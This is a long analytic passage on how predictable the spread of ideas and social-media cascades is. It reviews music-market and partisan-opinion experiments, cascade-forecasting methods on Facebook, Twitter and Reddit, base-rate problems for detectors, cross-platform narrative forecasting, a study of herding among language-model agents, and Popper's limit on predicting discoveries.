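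The two readings of the Music Lab conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of downloads, and van de Rijt measured how the songs ranked. A song can rank first in two worlds with 5% of the downloads in one and 15% in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that the amount of success varied. A government that wants to know whether a complaint will reach ten thousand people or a million needs to predict the amount, which chance affects more than rank.

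### Which party takes which side

Loyalties affect people's political opinions more than their choice of music downloads. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the design to politics in two experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. Each experiment had ten worlds, and participants said whether they agreed with statements on 20 issues. The researchers had tested the statements to find issues on which few people had a settled view, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In two of the worlds, people answered without knowing what others thought. In the other eight, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if they were level. The colour was updated after each answer.

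In the first experiment, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any issue in the two independent worlds. In the other eight worlds they split, and the average gap between the shares of each party that agreed with a statement more than doubled, from 8–10 percentage points to 21–29.

The parties took different sides in different worlds. In one world, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while Democrats backed statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. Most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it in one world, and the reverse happened in four others. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in at least one world and less supportive in at least one other. Any two worlds had a 49% chance of differing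 on which party favoured an issue, about the same as a coin toss.

The first ten people to answer had a large effect on the later answers. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after them, so it explains about 45% of the variance in the later gap. The gap in the independent worlds, which reflects the appeal of the statement itself, had a correlation of only 0.18 and explains about 3%. A forecast made before release can use only the statement's own appeal.

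The second experiment used the same 20 issues and showed other people's views in the same way, but turned the survey into a game. Before giving their own opinion, participants chose an explanation for their party's likely position and then predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. Macy and colleagues expected the game to strengthen social influence, but it had the opposite effect, apparently because the extra steps made people think about the content. The independent worlds now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). So how predictable an opinion is depends partly on the setting in which people encounter it.

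Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging over time, but their design helped early leads survive. The colour showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so a dissenting answer changed it only if the lead flipped. In the Music Lab, by contrast, every download of an unpopular song raised its count a little and made another download more likely. The researchers chose the colour design deliberately, arguing that in real life people usually know which party backs a policy but not how large the majority is. That seems right for party politics, but less so for a post with a share count beneath it.

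### When an early lead locks in

These conflicting results are compatible if the size of an option's lead and the mere fact that it leads influence people separately. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) consider people who choose one after another between two options, A and B, where A is slightly less appealing. When the two are equally popular, d is the chance that a person picks B minus the chance that they pick A. The marginal majority effect, M, is the jump in the chance of picking A when A goes from just behind to just ahead. They prove that if M is larger than d, the group can settle permanently on A.

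Suppose 45% of people pick A when the options are level, so d is 10 points. If people care strongly about which option is ahead, the chance of picking A might jump from 38% to 52% when A takes the lead, which makes M 14 points. Most newcomers then choose A whenever it is narrowly ahead, and the lead can sustain itself. If the chance rises only from 42% to 48%, M is 6 points, and a narrow lead for A disappears because most newcomers still pick B.

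The proof shows only that a large M is enough for lock-in. To see how well M predicts lock-in in practice, Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three multiple-worlds experiments, including those of Macy and van de Rijt. Lock-in always occurred when M was larger than d and rarely otherwise.

Chance matters most between ideas of nearly equal appeal. The first few people to adopt one can decide the outcome, particularly when everyone can easily see which idea is ahead, as with trending lists, bestseller labels and party colours. If one idea is much more attractive than its rival, early luck will not help the rival for long. A forecaster can therefore often rule out the weak ideas but has trouble choosing among the good ones.

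### Simulated cascades

Martin and colleagues instead looked for the limit in a simulated version of Twitter, where they knew everything. The network had seven million users, a few of whom had enormous followings, as on the real site. An item started with one user and spread in rounds. Each newly reached user passed it to each neighbour who had not yet seen it, independently and with a fixed probability. The item's quality was represented by its reproduction number, R. The researchers simulated 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R, or eight billion in total. Because they could repeat the same item from the same user, they could measure directly how much of the variance was due to chance.

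When every item had the same R, between 0.2 and 0.3, the best possible R² was 0.93. The items differed only in their starting users, so knowing who posted an item was enough to predict most of its reach, and the remaining 7% of the variation was due to chance.

When quality varied, the limit fell sharply. With an average R of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so that most items had an R between 0.14 and 0.26, the best possible R² was 0.60, even with perfect knowledge of each item's R and starting user.

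Moving the averages of ideas A and B apart made prediction easier because the luck of each idea stayed the same. In a cascade, however, luck grows quickly with R, and more variety made prediction harder. In the simple model where the number of shares each post gets follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of a cascade's size is R/(1 − R)³, which is 0.39 when R is 0.2, 4 when R is 0.5 and 900 when R is 0.9. At 0.9 the average cascade has ten posts, but the standard deviation is 30. Martin and colleagues think predictability probably dropped because variety lets in a few items with a higher R, which have the largest and least predictable cascades and therefore account for much of the total variance.

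Nobody knows an item's quality perfectly, so the researchers also gave the forecaster a noisy estimate of R. With R at 0.3, the best possible R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. All items had the same quality in these runs, and variation in quality would lower the limit further.

Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the 0.48 they reached on Twitter. Their simulations make this plausible but depend on assumptions. The 15% figure is one point on a curve, chosen to illustrate the effect rather than measured from how much real posts differ. If real posts differ less, a better model has more room to improve. The simulated contagion is also very simple. Its network never changes, no algorithm decides what users see, and users have unlimited attention. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that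 a more realistic model might give different limits.

### From songs and simulations to real ideas

The experiments used songs by unknown bands and political statements that people had rarely thought about. Religious and ideological commitments clearly shape opinions on questions such as abortion, as Macy and colleagues point out, and a few early voices would be unlikely to reverse the parties' positions on them. The results therefore apply best to new ideas on which the public is undecided, which are also the ideas that an actor practising preemptive influence most wants to forecast.

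The social worlds were also small. The average song received about 17 downloads per world in the first run of the Music Lab and about 21 in the second, so a few keen visitors could change the order of the songs. Van de Rijt's results suggest that larger groups would correct many of these accidents, at least where people can easily find the less popular options. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets than it was on their website, because advertising, critics and media coverage add to it. Stronger influence would make success depend more on chance, and the experiments cannot show whether this would outweigh the effect of larger groups.

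Evidence that individuals are predictable does not show that the spread of ideas is. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) estimated from Twitter users' past writing how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next word they would post. For most users, it could do so between 40% and 70% of the time. The posts of a user's closest contacts contained about 95% of the available predictive information, so someone could build a fairly good profile of a person who had never joined the site from those contacts' posts. But the Music Lab's eight worlds had very similar audiences, and a forecaster who knew everyone's taste still could not have predicted which songs the first few visitors would happen to click on.

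Another reason ideas may be more predictable than single posts is that an idea spreads through many cascades, so luck partly averages out. Suppose ideas A and B each spread through 100 posts, and every post behaves as in the earlier example. A then gets 1,000 shares on average and B gets 3,000, with standard deviations of only 100 and 200. The best possible R² rises from 0.29 for single posts to about 0.98 for the totals. The same averaging explains why the forecasts of Bakshy and colleagues were poor for single posts but very accurate for groups of users.

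That calculation assumes that the 100 cascades are independent, but they rarely are. A news event, a famous supporter or a change in a platform's ranking can make all of them larger or smaller at once. In the political experiments, one colour shaped the answers of everybody who came later. The real limit for a narrative probably lies between the two figures, depending on how much the people who repeat a claim are reacting to the same signals.

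### When the audience is made of AI agents

AI might also make the spread of ideas less predictable. Programs based on language models increasingly choose, rank and recommend content, and they can respond to each other's choices as people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 AI agents from 13 language models. Each agent had an invented persona with an age, a background and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, some agents saw no recommendation counts, while others saw them in a random or sorted list.

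All 13 groups of agents were less predictable than the human participants of 2006 when the counts were in random order, and ten of the 13 were less predictable when the list was sorted. Models that do not reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people under both conditions. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world generally predicted the later ranking better than the songs' own appeal did. Human worlds drifted back towards quality in 15 of 16 cases, but the AI worlds moved sometimes towards it and sometimes away, and their average change with the sorted list was close to zero.

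Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, each had to choose exactly four songs, and every world contained copies of a single model. The agents also could not talk to each other or try to persuade one another, as they might on a real platform. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the sorted list, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But the stronger models were not reliably better at recovering from a false start.

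## Forecasting growth from the first shares

In the Music Lab, and in the political experiments of Macy and colleagues, the choices of the first few people shaped what came later. This makes success hard to predict before release. Forecasts improve once an idea has begun to spread, because much of the effect of chance can already be seen in those first choices.

In the simple cascade model, observing the first shares can make forecasts much more accurate. Suppose each post leads to half a share on average, so that R is 0.5. Before release, the expected cascade has 2 posts and the standard deviation is also 2, so a typical error is as large as the forecast. Now suppose that one cascade has, by luck, reached 100 posts, and that the followers of the latest 20 have not yet reacted. Each of those 20 will lead to one more post on average, counting the shares of its shares, so the best forecast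 is 120 posts. The standard deviation is about 9, less than 8% of the forecast. The forecaster can count the first 100 posts, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from 20 separate chains, whose luck partly averages out.

In practice nobody knows R in advance. Early shares also help to estimate it, since how quickly people pass something on is evidence of how much they want to share it.

### Will a photo double its shares?

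In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) tested this kind of forecast on Facebook photos. They took all the cascades that had reached some number of shares, k, and predicted whether each would end above or below the group's median final size. Half end above the median by definition, so random guessing is right 50% of the time whatever k is. Predicting how large a cascade will become is a weaker test, because nearly all cascades stay small and a model can score well by always answering "small". Adding many more huge cascades to the data would fix that, but the test would no longer resemble real life.

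That median is close to 2k. The sizes of Facebook cascades roughly follow a power law with an exponent of about 2, so of the cascades that reach k shares, a fraction k/x goes on to reach x shares. Half of them reach the median, so k/x = 1/2 and x = 2k. The task is therefore to predict whether a cascade with 5 shares will reach 10, or whether one with 25 will reach 50. A larger k gives the forecaster more information but requires a forecast further into the future.

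The researchers used photos that people and organisations had posted publicly in June 2013 and tracked each photo's shares for 28 days. They kept the 150,572 photos with at least five shares, which had a total of 9.2 million shares. For each photo, they recorded the information Facebook had at the fifth share and trained a classifier to predict whether the photo would reach ten shares. They also trained it on one kind of information at a time.

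| What the classifier knew at the fifth share | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The photo and its caption | 56% |
| The account that posted it | 64% |
| The shape of the cascade and the links between the first sharers | 67% |
| The accounts that shared it first | 73% |
| The timing of the first shares and views | 78% |
| Everything together | 79.5% |

Speed was the best signal. The average time between the later of the five shares alone gave 73% accuracy. Content was the weakest signal, and the emotional tone of the caption did no better than guessing. Without any timing information, the classifier was still right more than 70% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 93% when it only had to tell the top quarter of photos from the bottom quarter.

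Accuracy depended heavily on who posted the photo. It was above 80% for photos from pages, the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public bodies, but slightly under 70% for photos from ordinary users. Pages started 81% of the cascades, and the median page had about 74,000 followers, compared with about 1,000 friends and subscribers for the median user. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pages are easier to predict because a few well-connected accounts carry much of the spread. A government would therefore find it harder to forecast a rumour spreading among ordinary people.

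It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 shares would get another 25 than whether one with 5 would get another 5. But the first shares were much less useful for ranking photos that ended up with at least 1,000 shares or so than for ranking those that ended up with 100 or 200. Nearly all the very large cascades had started well, so a good start did little to distinguish them.

Going from 5 shares to 10 is also a modest success. Only 11% of the cascades that pages started, and 2% of those that users started, reached 100 shares. A classifier that predicts the next doubling correctly four times out of five may still be poor at finding the rare photo that millions will see, and may raise false alarms when used for that purpose.

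### Ten copies of the same photo

Cheng and colleagues were partly replying to the Music Lab experiment, in which the same song could do well with one set of listeners and badly with another. Facebook offered a natural version of that experiment because people often upload the same picture independently. An image-matching program found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 cascades in all. Within a group, one or a few copies usually got most of the shares. The average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when all copies are shared equally to 1 when one copy gets every share, was 0.79.

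The researchers then drew ten copies at random from each group and trained a model to predict, from the early part of each cascade, which copy would grow largest. It chose correctly in 49.7% of groups, compared with 10% for guessing. Speed was again the best predictor, and a copy that spread faster than the others at the start usually stayed ahead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same photo has "widely and predictably varying outcomes".

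Their figures imply that the largest copy was among the model's first two choices in at most about 78% of groups, not almost every time, as they state. This limit follows from how often the model ranked the largest copy first and from its mean reciprocal rank of 0.662, which is the average score when the model gets 1 point for ranking the largest copy first, 1/2 for ranking it second, 1/3 for third and so on.

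The result refutes the claim that a cascade's growth is random throughout and so cannot be forecast at any stage, but not Salganik and colleagues' narrower claim about how well a song's appeal predicts its success before anyone has chosen it. The model in the photo test used only data that already reflected early luck, and it could not predict beforehand which copy would be lucky.

The copies were also uploaded at different times, some by pages with huge followings and others by private individuals. In groups with at least ten uploads, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth, perhaps because the friends of later uploaders had already seen the picture. The inequality between copies therefore reflects differences in audience and timing as well as chance, so it cannot be used to measure inherent unpredictability.

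### What the speed of sharing reveals

To study what such a classifier learns, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016) repeated the five-share test in *Predictability of Popularity* with data from four other sites. They counted songs marked as favourites on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, highly rated books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. Accuracy ranged from 73% for books to 83% for Twitter links, so the earlier result was not specific to Facebook.

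But a model given only the time an item took to get its fifth adopter achieved about 97% of the full model's accuracy on every site. A timing model trained on one site also worked on the others, with accuracy falling by at most about five percentage points, even though a typical item took one day to get five adopters on Flickr and 15 days on Goodreads. The other features did not transfer between sites. For 12 of the 25 features the researchers checked, a higher value went with greater popularity on some sites and lower popularity on others. Dense friendships among the first adopters, for example, went with greater popularity on Flickr but lower popularity on Last.fm.

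The researchers then compared only items that had reached five adopters in about the same time. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites with enough data for this test. An observer can therefore favor an item with a fast start over one with a slow start, but has little basis for choosing between two items that started equally fast. Shulman and colleagues point out that the cause of a fast start is unclear. The item may be good, or a site's feed may have featured it early, in which case the forecast is partly based on the platform's own decisions.

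Newer data also suggest that early speed matters. In *Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Model Social Media Virality*, Koong and Karniadakis (2026) tracked posts on X between November 2025 and January 2026. When they fitted a model to the growth curves of 348 posts, growth in the first hour mattered a great deal and the author's follower count hardly at all. The posts came from keyword searches about technology and start-ups. The model described only the shape of each curve and did not forecast how large a post would become.

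### From share times to a final count

Knowing how many shares a post will eventually get is more useful than knowing that it will probably double. To predict that total, many researchers use a *self-exciting point process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Earthquake researchers developed such models because one earthquake sets off others. Sharing on a social network works similarly, because each share shows the post to new people, some of whom share it too.

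*SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) makes a forecast of this kind for Twitter. It uses the time of each retweet, the number of followers of each person who retweeted, and a curve for how long people take to react. The researchers estimated the curve once for the whole network, from 15 tweets by accounts with very large followings. The curve is flat for five minutes and then falls slowly. It implies that about a fifth of the retweets a post will get from a set of followers come in the first five minutes, and a little over half within the first hour.

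The calculation has three steps.

1. Count the followers of everybody who has posted or retweeted the message, and call the total N. Then work out how much of that audience has already had its chance to react, and call this Nₑ. A follower who received the tweet an hour ago counts as a little over half a person, because people who are going to retweet it have a little over a 50% chance of having done so by then.
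2. Divide the number of retweets so far, S, by Nₑ. The result, p, is the chance that a person who sees the tweet retweets it. Zhao and colleagues call this its infectiousness.
3. The rest of the audience, N − Nₑ, should produce p × (N − Nₑ) further retweets directly. Each of those starts a chain of its own. If a typical person who retweets has n followers, each retweet leads to p × n more, which is the reproduction number R, and the average chain has 1/(1 − R) retweets in it.

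Putting the steps together gives

final retweets = S + p × (N − Nₑ) / (1 − p × n)

Suppose someone with 15,000 followers posts a tweet, and 50 people with 100 followers each retweet it. N is 20,000. If half of that audience has had its chance to react, Nₑ is 10,000 and p is 50/10,000, or 0.005. The other half should produce 50 more retweets directly. R is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so each of those starts a chain of two retweets on average, including itself, and the forecast is 50 + 100 = 150 retweets in total. If later retweeters average 190 followers instead of 100, R is 0.95 and the forecast rises to 1,050.

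If R is 1 or more, the formula gives infinity, and the method makes no forecast until the tweet's spread slows and R falls below 1. Zhao and colleagues also let p change over time, estimating it mostly from recent retweets, and scaled down the expected future growth to allow for news going stale. They set the size of this reduction to what worked best on past tweets, so the method's accuracy depends on calibration as well as on the model.

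They tested it on a complete month of Twitter from the autumn of 2011, fitting it on one week's tweets and forecasting the retweet counts of tweets from the following eight days. Ten minutes after a tweet was posted, the median error was 25% of the final count. After an hour it was 15%, about 30% better than the rival methods. For one tweet in 20, however, the forecast after an hour was still off by more than 62%. They also kept a running list of the 500 tweets with the highest forecasts. Of the 100 tweets that ended up with the most retweets, 78 were on the list ten minutes after they were posted.

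These figures apply to tweets that were already doing well. The test included only tweets that finished with at least 50 retweets, and the method did not start forecasting a tweet until it had 50. The median tweet in the training data finished with 110, so the first forecast for such a tweet would come after almost half of its retweets.

The method also cannot give early forecasts for some of the fastest-growing posts. It gave none for 1.8% of the tweets after 15 minutes, and for 1.3% after an hour, because they were still growing too fast. One was a tweet about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi that mentioned the singer Justin Bieber, and that the carmaker Chevrolet's account retweeted about half an hour later. It was the fifth most retweeted tweet in the test. It made the list of 500 after 30 minutes, so a censor or a campaign manager would have known early that it was going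 to be big, but the method could not estimate its final size for the first 70 minutes.

### The same idea inside a platform

Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, adapted the approach to Facebook, where most of the team worked. One purpose was content moderation. Facebook's reviewers work through a queue of posts that users or software have flagged as possibly harmful, and a forecast of each post's future views helps put the most urgent first.

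A platform has too many posts to recalculate a formula over every past view, so the team chose a version in which influence fades at a constant rate. The expected number of future views is then the current number of views per hour divided by the decay rate. A post gaining 1,000 views an hour, with a decay rate of 0.1 per hour, should get 10,000 more, half of them within about seven hours. A second model estimates the decay rate from Facebook's data on the post and its page. The system can forecast views over any period, such as the next six hours or the next four days. In all, it used 1,889 facts about each post, its page and how people had responded so far.

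On 100,000 posts from public pages, Facebook's model had a median error of 57%, against 70% for a version of SEISMIC adapted to Facebook. Both are far worse than the 15% on Twitter, though the tests differ in several ways. Facebook's model forecast views, most of which depend on what the feed shows, and its test included small posts, which the Twitter test left out. The model was much better at ranking posts, which is enough for a moderation queue. Its forecast order had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order.

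Forecasting is harder for people outside the platforms, because most self-exciting models need the exact time of each share, which platforms rarely publish. Koong and Karniadakis tested three self-exciting models using only hourly totals from X, starting each forecast from a post's first recorded total. The models closely reproduced the growth curves of only 13 to 21% of new posts, compared with 44% for a decades-old formula for the adoption of new products.

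### Neural models and tests on later data

Since about 2017, researchers have tried to improve on these methods with neural networks that learn from the full record of who shared what from whom. Many of their papers report better scores than earlier ones, but most split the data into training and test sets at random, as Somvanshi and colleagues did with Reddit posts. A random split lets later information into the training data, a problem researchers call *data leakage*. The same objection applies to some extent to the Facebook photo study, because it trained and tested on photos from the same month.

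Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, tested seven existing models on four sets of data, once with the data split at random between training and testing, and once with each model forecasting a period later than anything in its training data. They measured the squared error in the logarithm of future growth, so lower is better. The largest change was for CasFlow, a 2021 model, whose error on citations between physics papers rose 151%, from 1.06 with the random split to 2.66 on later data. All seven models' errors rose by at least 38% on the citation data.

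The effect was much smaller on social media. On Twitter hashtags, six of the seven models did slightly better on later data than with the random split. On Weibo posts, four did better and three did worse. The 151% is the extreme case, and it comes from citations to papers, which accumulate over years. Some of the change in error may also reflect a different task rather than leakage, because the random split follows every item from its first day, while the stricter test starts tracking all items on the same date, whatever their age.

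The ranking did change on nearly every dataset. CasFlow fell from first to fifth on citations, and CasCN, a 2019 model, fell from third to last on Weibo. On Twitter, CasCN did better on later data than VNOIP, a model from 2026, so seven years of more elaborate designs had brought no improvement on that test. The overall winner was CasTemp, which Peng and colleagues designed as a simple reference. They also designed the benchmark, so its win is not surprising, but CasTemp also trained in under a minute on the Twitter data, compared with nearly two hours for the fastest rival. Even its forecasts of future growth for Twitter hashtags were typically off by a factor of two to three, depending on the base of the logarithm.

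None of this suggests that forecasts from early spread have improved as much as training on click records improved forecasts for headlines. Much of the available information seems to be in the speed of the first shares, which simple models already use.

### How much time is left

Waiting improves a forecast from early spread but uses up the audience.

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* measured the first half of that trade-off on 46,578 memes, about 5% of which counted as viral. The researchers trained their models on posts from late March to mid-May 2025 and tested them on posts from the rest of May. They scored the forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and was about 0.05 here for guessing. The score was 0.43 after half an hour, 0.54 after one hour, 0.65 after two and 0.80 after seven. No model that used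 only the memes' content scored above 0.13. The half-hour forecast relied mostly on who had posted the meme and in which community, while later forecasts relied mostly on how fast people were responding.

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured how quickly a tweet's audience runs out. In January 2023, when Twitter had just begun to publish view counts for every tweet, they repeatedly checked the counts of several thousand tweets. Views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting. After 20 minutes a typical tweet had about a quarter of the views it would have after a day, and the median tweet reached half of its one-day views after 80 minutes.

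Most posts get little attention after the first day. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of views after 24 hours, though this overstates their own data, since about a third of the tweets gained more than 10% over the next two days. The median tweet in their sample had only seven views after half an hour, but bigger posts do not last much longer. The tweets in Zhao and colleagues' data, all with at least 50 retweets, got 75% of their retweets within six hours on average. Among the posts on X that Koong and Karniadakis modelled, the median post had 96% of its two-day total of likes, comments and reposts by the 23rd hour.

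These studies suggest that the window for acting on a forecast is a few hours for a single post on a fast platform. An hour after posting, the Twitter forecast was off by 15% for the median successful tweet, and a typical tweet still had more than half of its views to come. By the sixth hour, most of the spread was over. The window seems to be longer on slower sites such as Goodreads, where a typical book took 15 days to get five good ratings.

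A platform can act within hours because it already has the data and can change its feed immediately. An agency must first notice the post, get a decision and send the platform a request, which uses up much of the time available to act. If approval takes a day, the post has usually finished spreading.

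## Finding the few ideas that will matter

Studies of early spread usually start with items that have already had some success, such as photos with five shares or tweets with 50 retweets, and forecast which will grow further. An actor that wants advance warning has a harder task, because nearly all new claims fail to spread and it must pick out the few that will matter. It must also follow whole narratives rather than single posts.

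### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people make a million new claims, of which 100 will become important. A detector catches 95% of the important claims and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 important claims and 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so only 95 of the 10,094 flagged claims, or about 0.9%, will become important.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

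where b is the base rate (the fraction of all claims that will become important), c is the fraction of important claims that the detector catches, and w is the fraction of unimportant claims that it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, even a small w produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million claims were important, the same detector would be right 49% of the time. With only 100 important claims, half of its alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one unimportant claim in 10,500.

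Accuracy, the share of all claims that a detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The detector in the example is 99% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

Whether 10,094 alarms are too many depends on what the actor does about each one. The detector would be very useful to a platform, which could show the flagged claims to slightly fewer people. This would affect 1% of all claims, including 95 of the 100 important ones, and few people would notice, since most of the other flagged claims would have died out anyway.

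Fact-checking every alarm for an hour would take one person more than five years of working time. A government that answered every alarm with a public denial would draw attention to thousands of claims that hardly anyone had heard. Acting on every alarm makes sense only if influencing one important claim is worth about 106 interventions.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a second, equally good detector examined the 10,094 flagged claims and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 190 alarms would remain, of which 90 would be correct. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a claim that resembles past rumours is likely to mislead any system trained on those rumours. A check works best when it uses new information, such as how fast the claim is spreading, but the actor has to wait for that information.

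### Forecasting when a narrative will change platforms

In *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025) tested a system that forecasts when a narrative on one platform will appear on another. They used 5.7 million posts by about 991,000 users of X, TikTok, Telegram and Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The posts date from April to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign.

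People phrase the same claim differently on different platforms. After Hurricane Helene, for example, a user on X wrote that FEMA, the US disaster agency, was "blocking private rescue ops", while one on Telegram described "a deliberate resource control strategy". The system deals with this in four steps.

1. A language model reduces each post to its central claim. When the researchers checked this method on their data, a classifier could tell which of the four platforms a post came from 67% of the time using the original text, but only 26% of the time using the claim. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.
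2. Software groups similar claims into narratives.
3. The system links users who talk about the same narratives, whether or not they have ever interacted. A shared interest in an unusual narrative counts for more than one in a narrative that everybody is discussing.
4. To forecast whether a narrative on Telegram will reach X, the system finds the Telegram users whose interests are closest to those of each X user. It counts them, and also counts how many have mentioned the narrative in the past seven days. A classifier turns these counts into a forecast.

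The forecasts improved further when the classifier also used data on how often narratives had moved between the two platforms in the past. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests why. It found that Truth Social had only 1.7% of the posts about narratives that moved between it and X, but 18.9% of those narratives appeared on Truth Social first.

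Gerard and colleagues' system kept 97% of its performance when it used data from only 2.9% of active users, those with the most links to people on other platforms. These users' numbers of posts and likes were close to the median, so someone could get most of the warning by watching a few thousand fairly ordinary accounts. The researchers intend the system for fact-checkers and platform safety teams, but acknowledge that others could use it for surveillance.

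### What the 94% measures

The best-known result is an AUC of 0.94, which measures how well the system ranked narratives that moved above those that did not. Ballon's *What If We Could See Disinformation Coming?*, a 2026 article from the researchers' university, reports this as 94% "accuracy", but it is not the share of forecasts that were right.

The table shows the results for October and November 2024. The last column is calculated from the precision (the share of alarms that were right) and a combined score that the researchers published.

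| Forecast period | Cases in which the narrative moved | AUC | Alarms that were right | Moves caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 13.4% | 0.94 | 65% | about 67% |
| 7 days | 16.1% | 0.94 | 63% | about 84% |
| 14 days | 18.4% | 0.92 | 74% | about 63% |

These figures imply that the three-day forecasts were right in about 91% of cases, compared with 86.6% for a system that never raised an alarm.

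Moving to a new platform was also much more common than the event in a million-claim search. A narrative counted as having moved once it had ten posts on the new platform, at least 48 hours after appearing on the old one. Of the 10,679 narratives in the collection, 2,943 moved. Ten posts in the collection may represent many more on the whole platform, but most narratives that pass this test never become important. If ten of the moves had the impact of a national scandal, even a perfect forecast of every move would include about 293 others for each of those ten.

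At three days, the system wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the narratives that did not move. A detector with the same error rates, looking for 100 important claims among a million, would catch 67 of them and raise about 56,000 false alarms.

An operator can reduce false alarms by checking only the highest-scoring forecasts. In the seven-day test, 80% of the top 1% of forecasts were right, as were 60% of the top 5%. Gerard and colleagues also write that the top 5% captured 40% of all moves, but this does not fit their other figures. If 16.1% of cases were moves, the top 5% would contain 31% of them if every forecast were right, and about 19% if 60% were right.

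The system clearly did better than the alternatives in the test. Self-exciting models, which forecast a post's growth fairly well within one platform, had an AUC of only 0.57 at three days. A baseline that used a narrative's growth on its original platform did no better than chance, but its scores exactly match those of a model that flags every case, so the comparison does not show whether faster growth makes a narrative more likely to move to another platform.

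### The Springfield rumour

The researchers also ran the whole collection through the system in chronological order, as if the posts were arriving live. When the run reached 2 September 2024, the system flagged a rumour on Telegram that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and forecast that it would reach X within three days. According to press reports that Gerard and colleagues cite, the rumour began circulating on X on 5 September. There were 1,100 posts about it the next day and more than 9,000 the day after. Trump repeated it in the presidential debate on 10 September, which 67 million people watched. More than 30 bomb threats followed, and the town evacuated schools, hospitals and government buildings.

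Three days' warning would have given fact-checkers time to prepare, which is the use Patrick Gerard, who led the work, has in mind. But the researchers knew the outcome when they chose this example. They list other narratives that the system flagged correctly, such as claims that the government had created the hurricane and that Jill Biden was running the White House, but they don't list its false alarms. An analyst on 2 September would have seen the Springfield rumour among other flagged narratives, and the forecast would not have shown that a presidential candidate would repeat this one on television.

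Ballon traces the rumour not to Telegram but to neo-Nazis on Gab, a small social network, and to a resident's post in a private Facebook group. The collection included neither site. The forecast could still be useful, since it only has to come before the rumour reaches X, but it cannot identify where an idea began.

A test on old data also cannot show what an intervention would have achieved. The system detects that similar people on two platforms tend to take up the same narratives. This may be because one group copies the other, because both watch the same television channel, or because somebody is coordinating them. If both groups are reacting to a news story, suppressing the claim on Telegram will not stop it from appearing on X. Gerard and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish these causes. They add that an election may be an unusual period, and that their test assumed the narratives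 had already been grouped, whereas a live system would have to recognise new ones as they form.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Better data could fix some of these problems, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued for a limit that no data could remove. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the content of a discovery before making it, since anyone who could state it would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper applied this argument to every scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", so the limit would also apply to a more capable machine. For example, an analyst in 1850 could not have listed the theory of relativity as an idea to watch, because describing the theory would have required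 already knowing it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not yet know, then nobody knows it now, but this does not prove that there will be any. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but does not show that the exam contains such questions. The objection is logically correct but matters little in practice, since the essay itself expects unforeseen knowledge to keep influencing history.

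Another reply is that people can foresee a discovery in outline without knowing its details. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. A censor often needs only an outline. For example, the Russian list of 101 topics included the president's health, so it covered rumours that nobody had started yet.

Popper's argument also applies only to new knowledge, and many consequential claims contain none. The Springfield rumour, for example, was a familiar kind of hostile story about immigrants. When an idea is new, an actor can still react once somebody has stated it. The argument therefore rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but not the weaker version of preemptive influence, which relies on reacting quickly.

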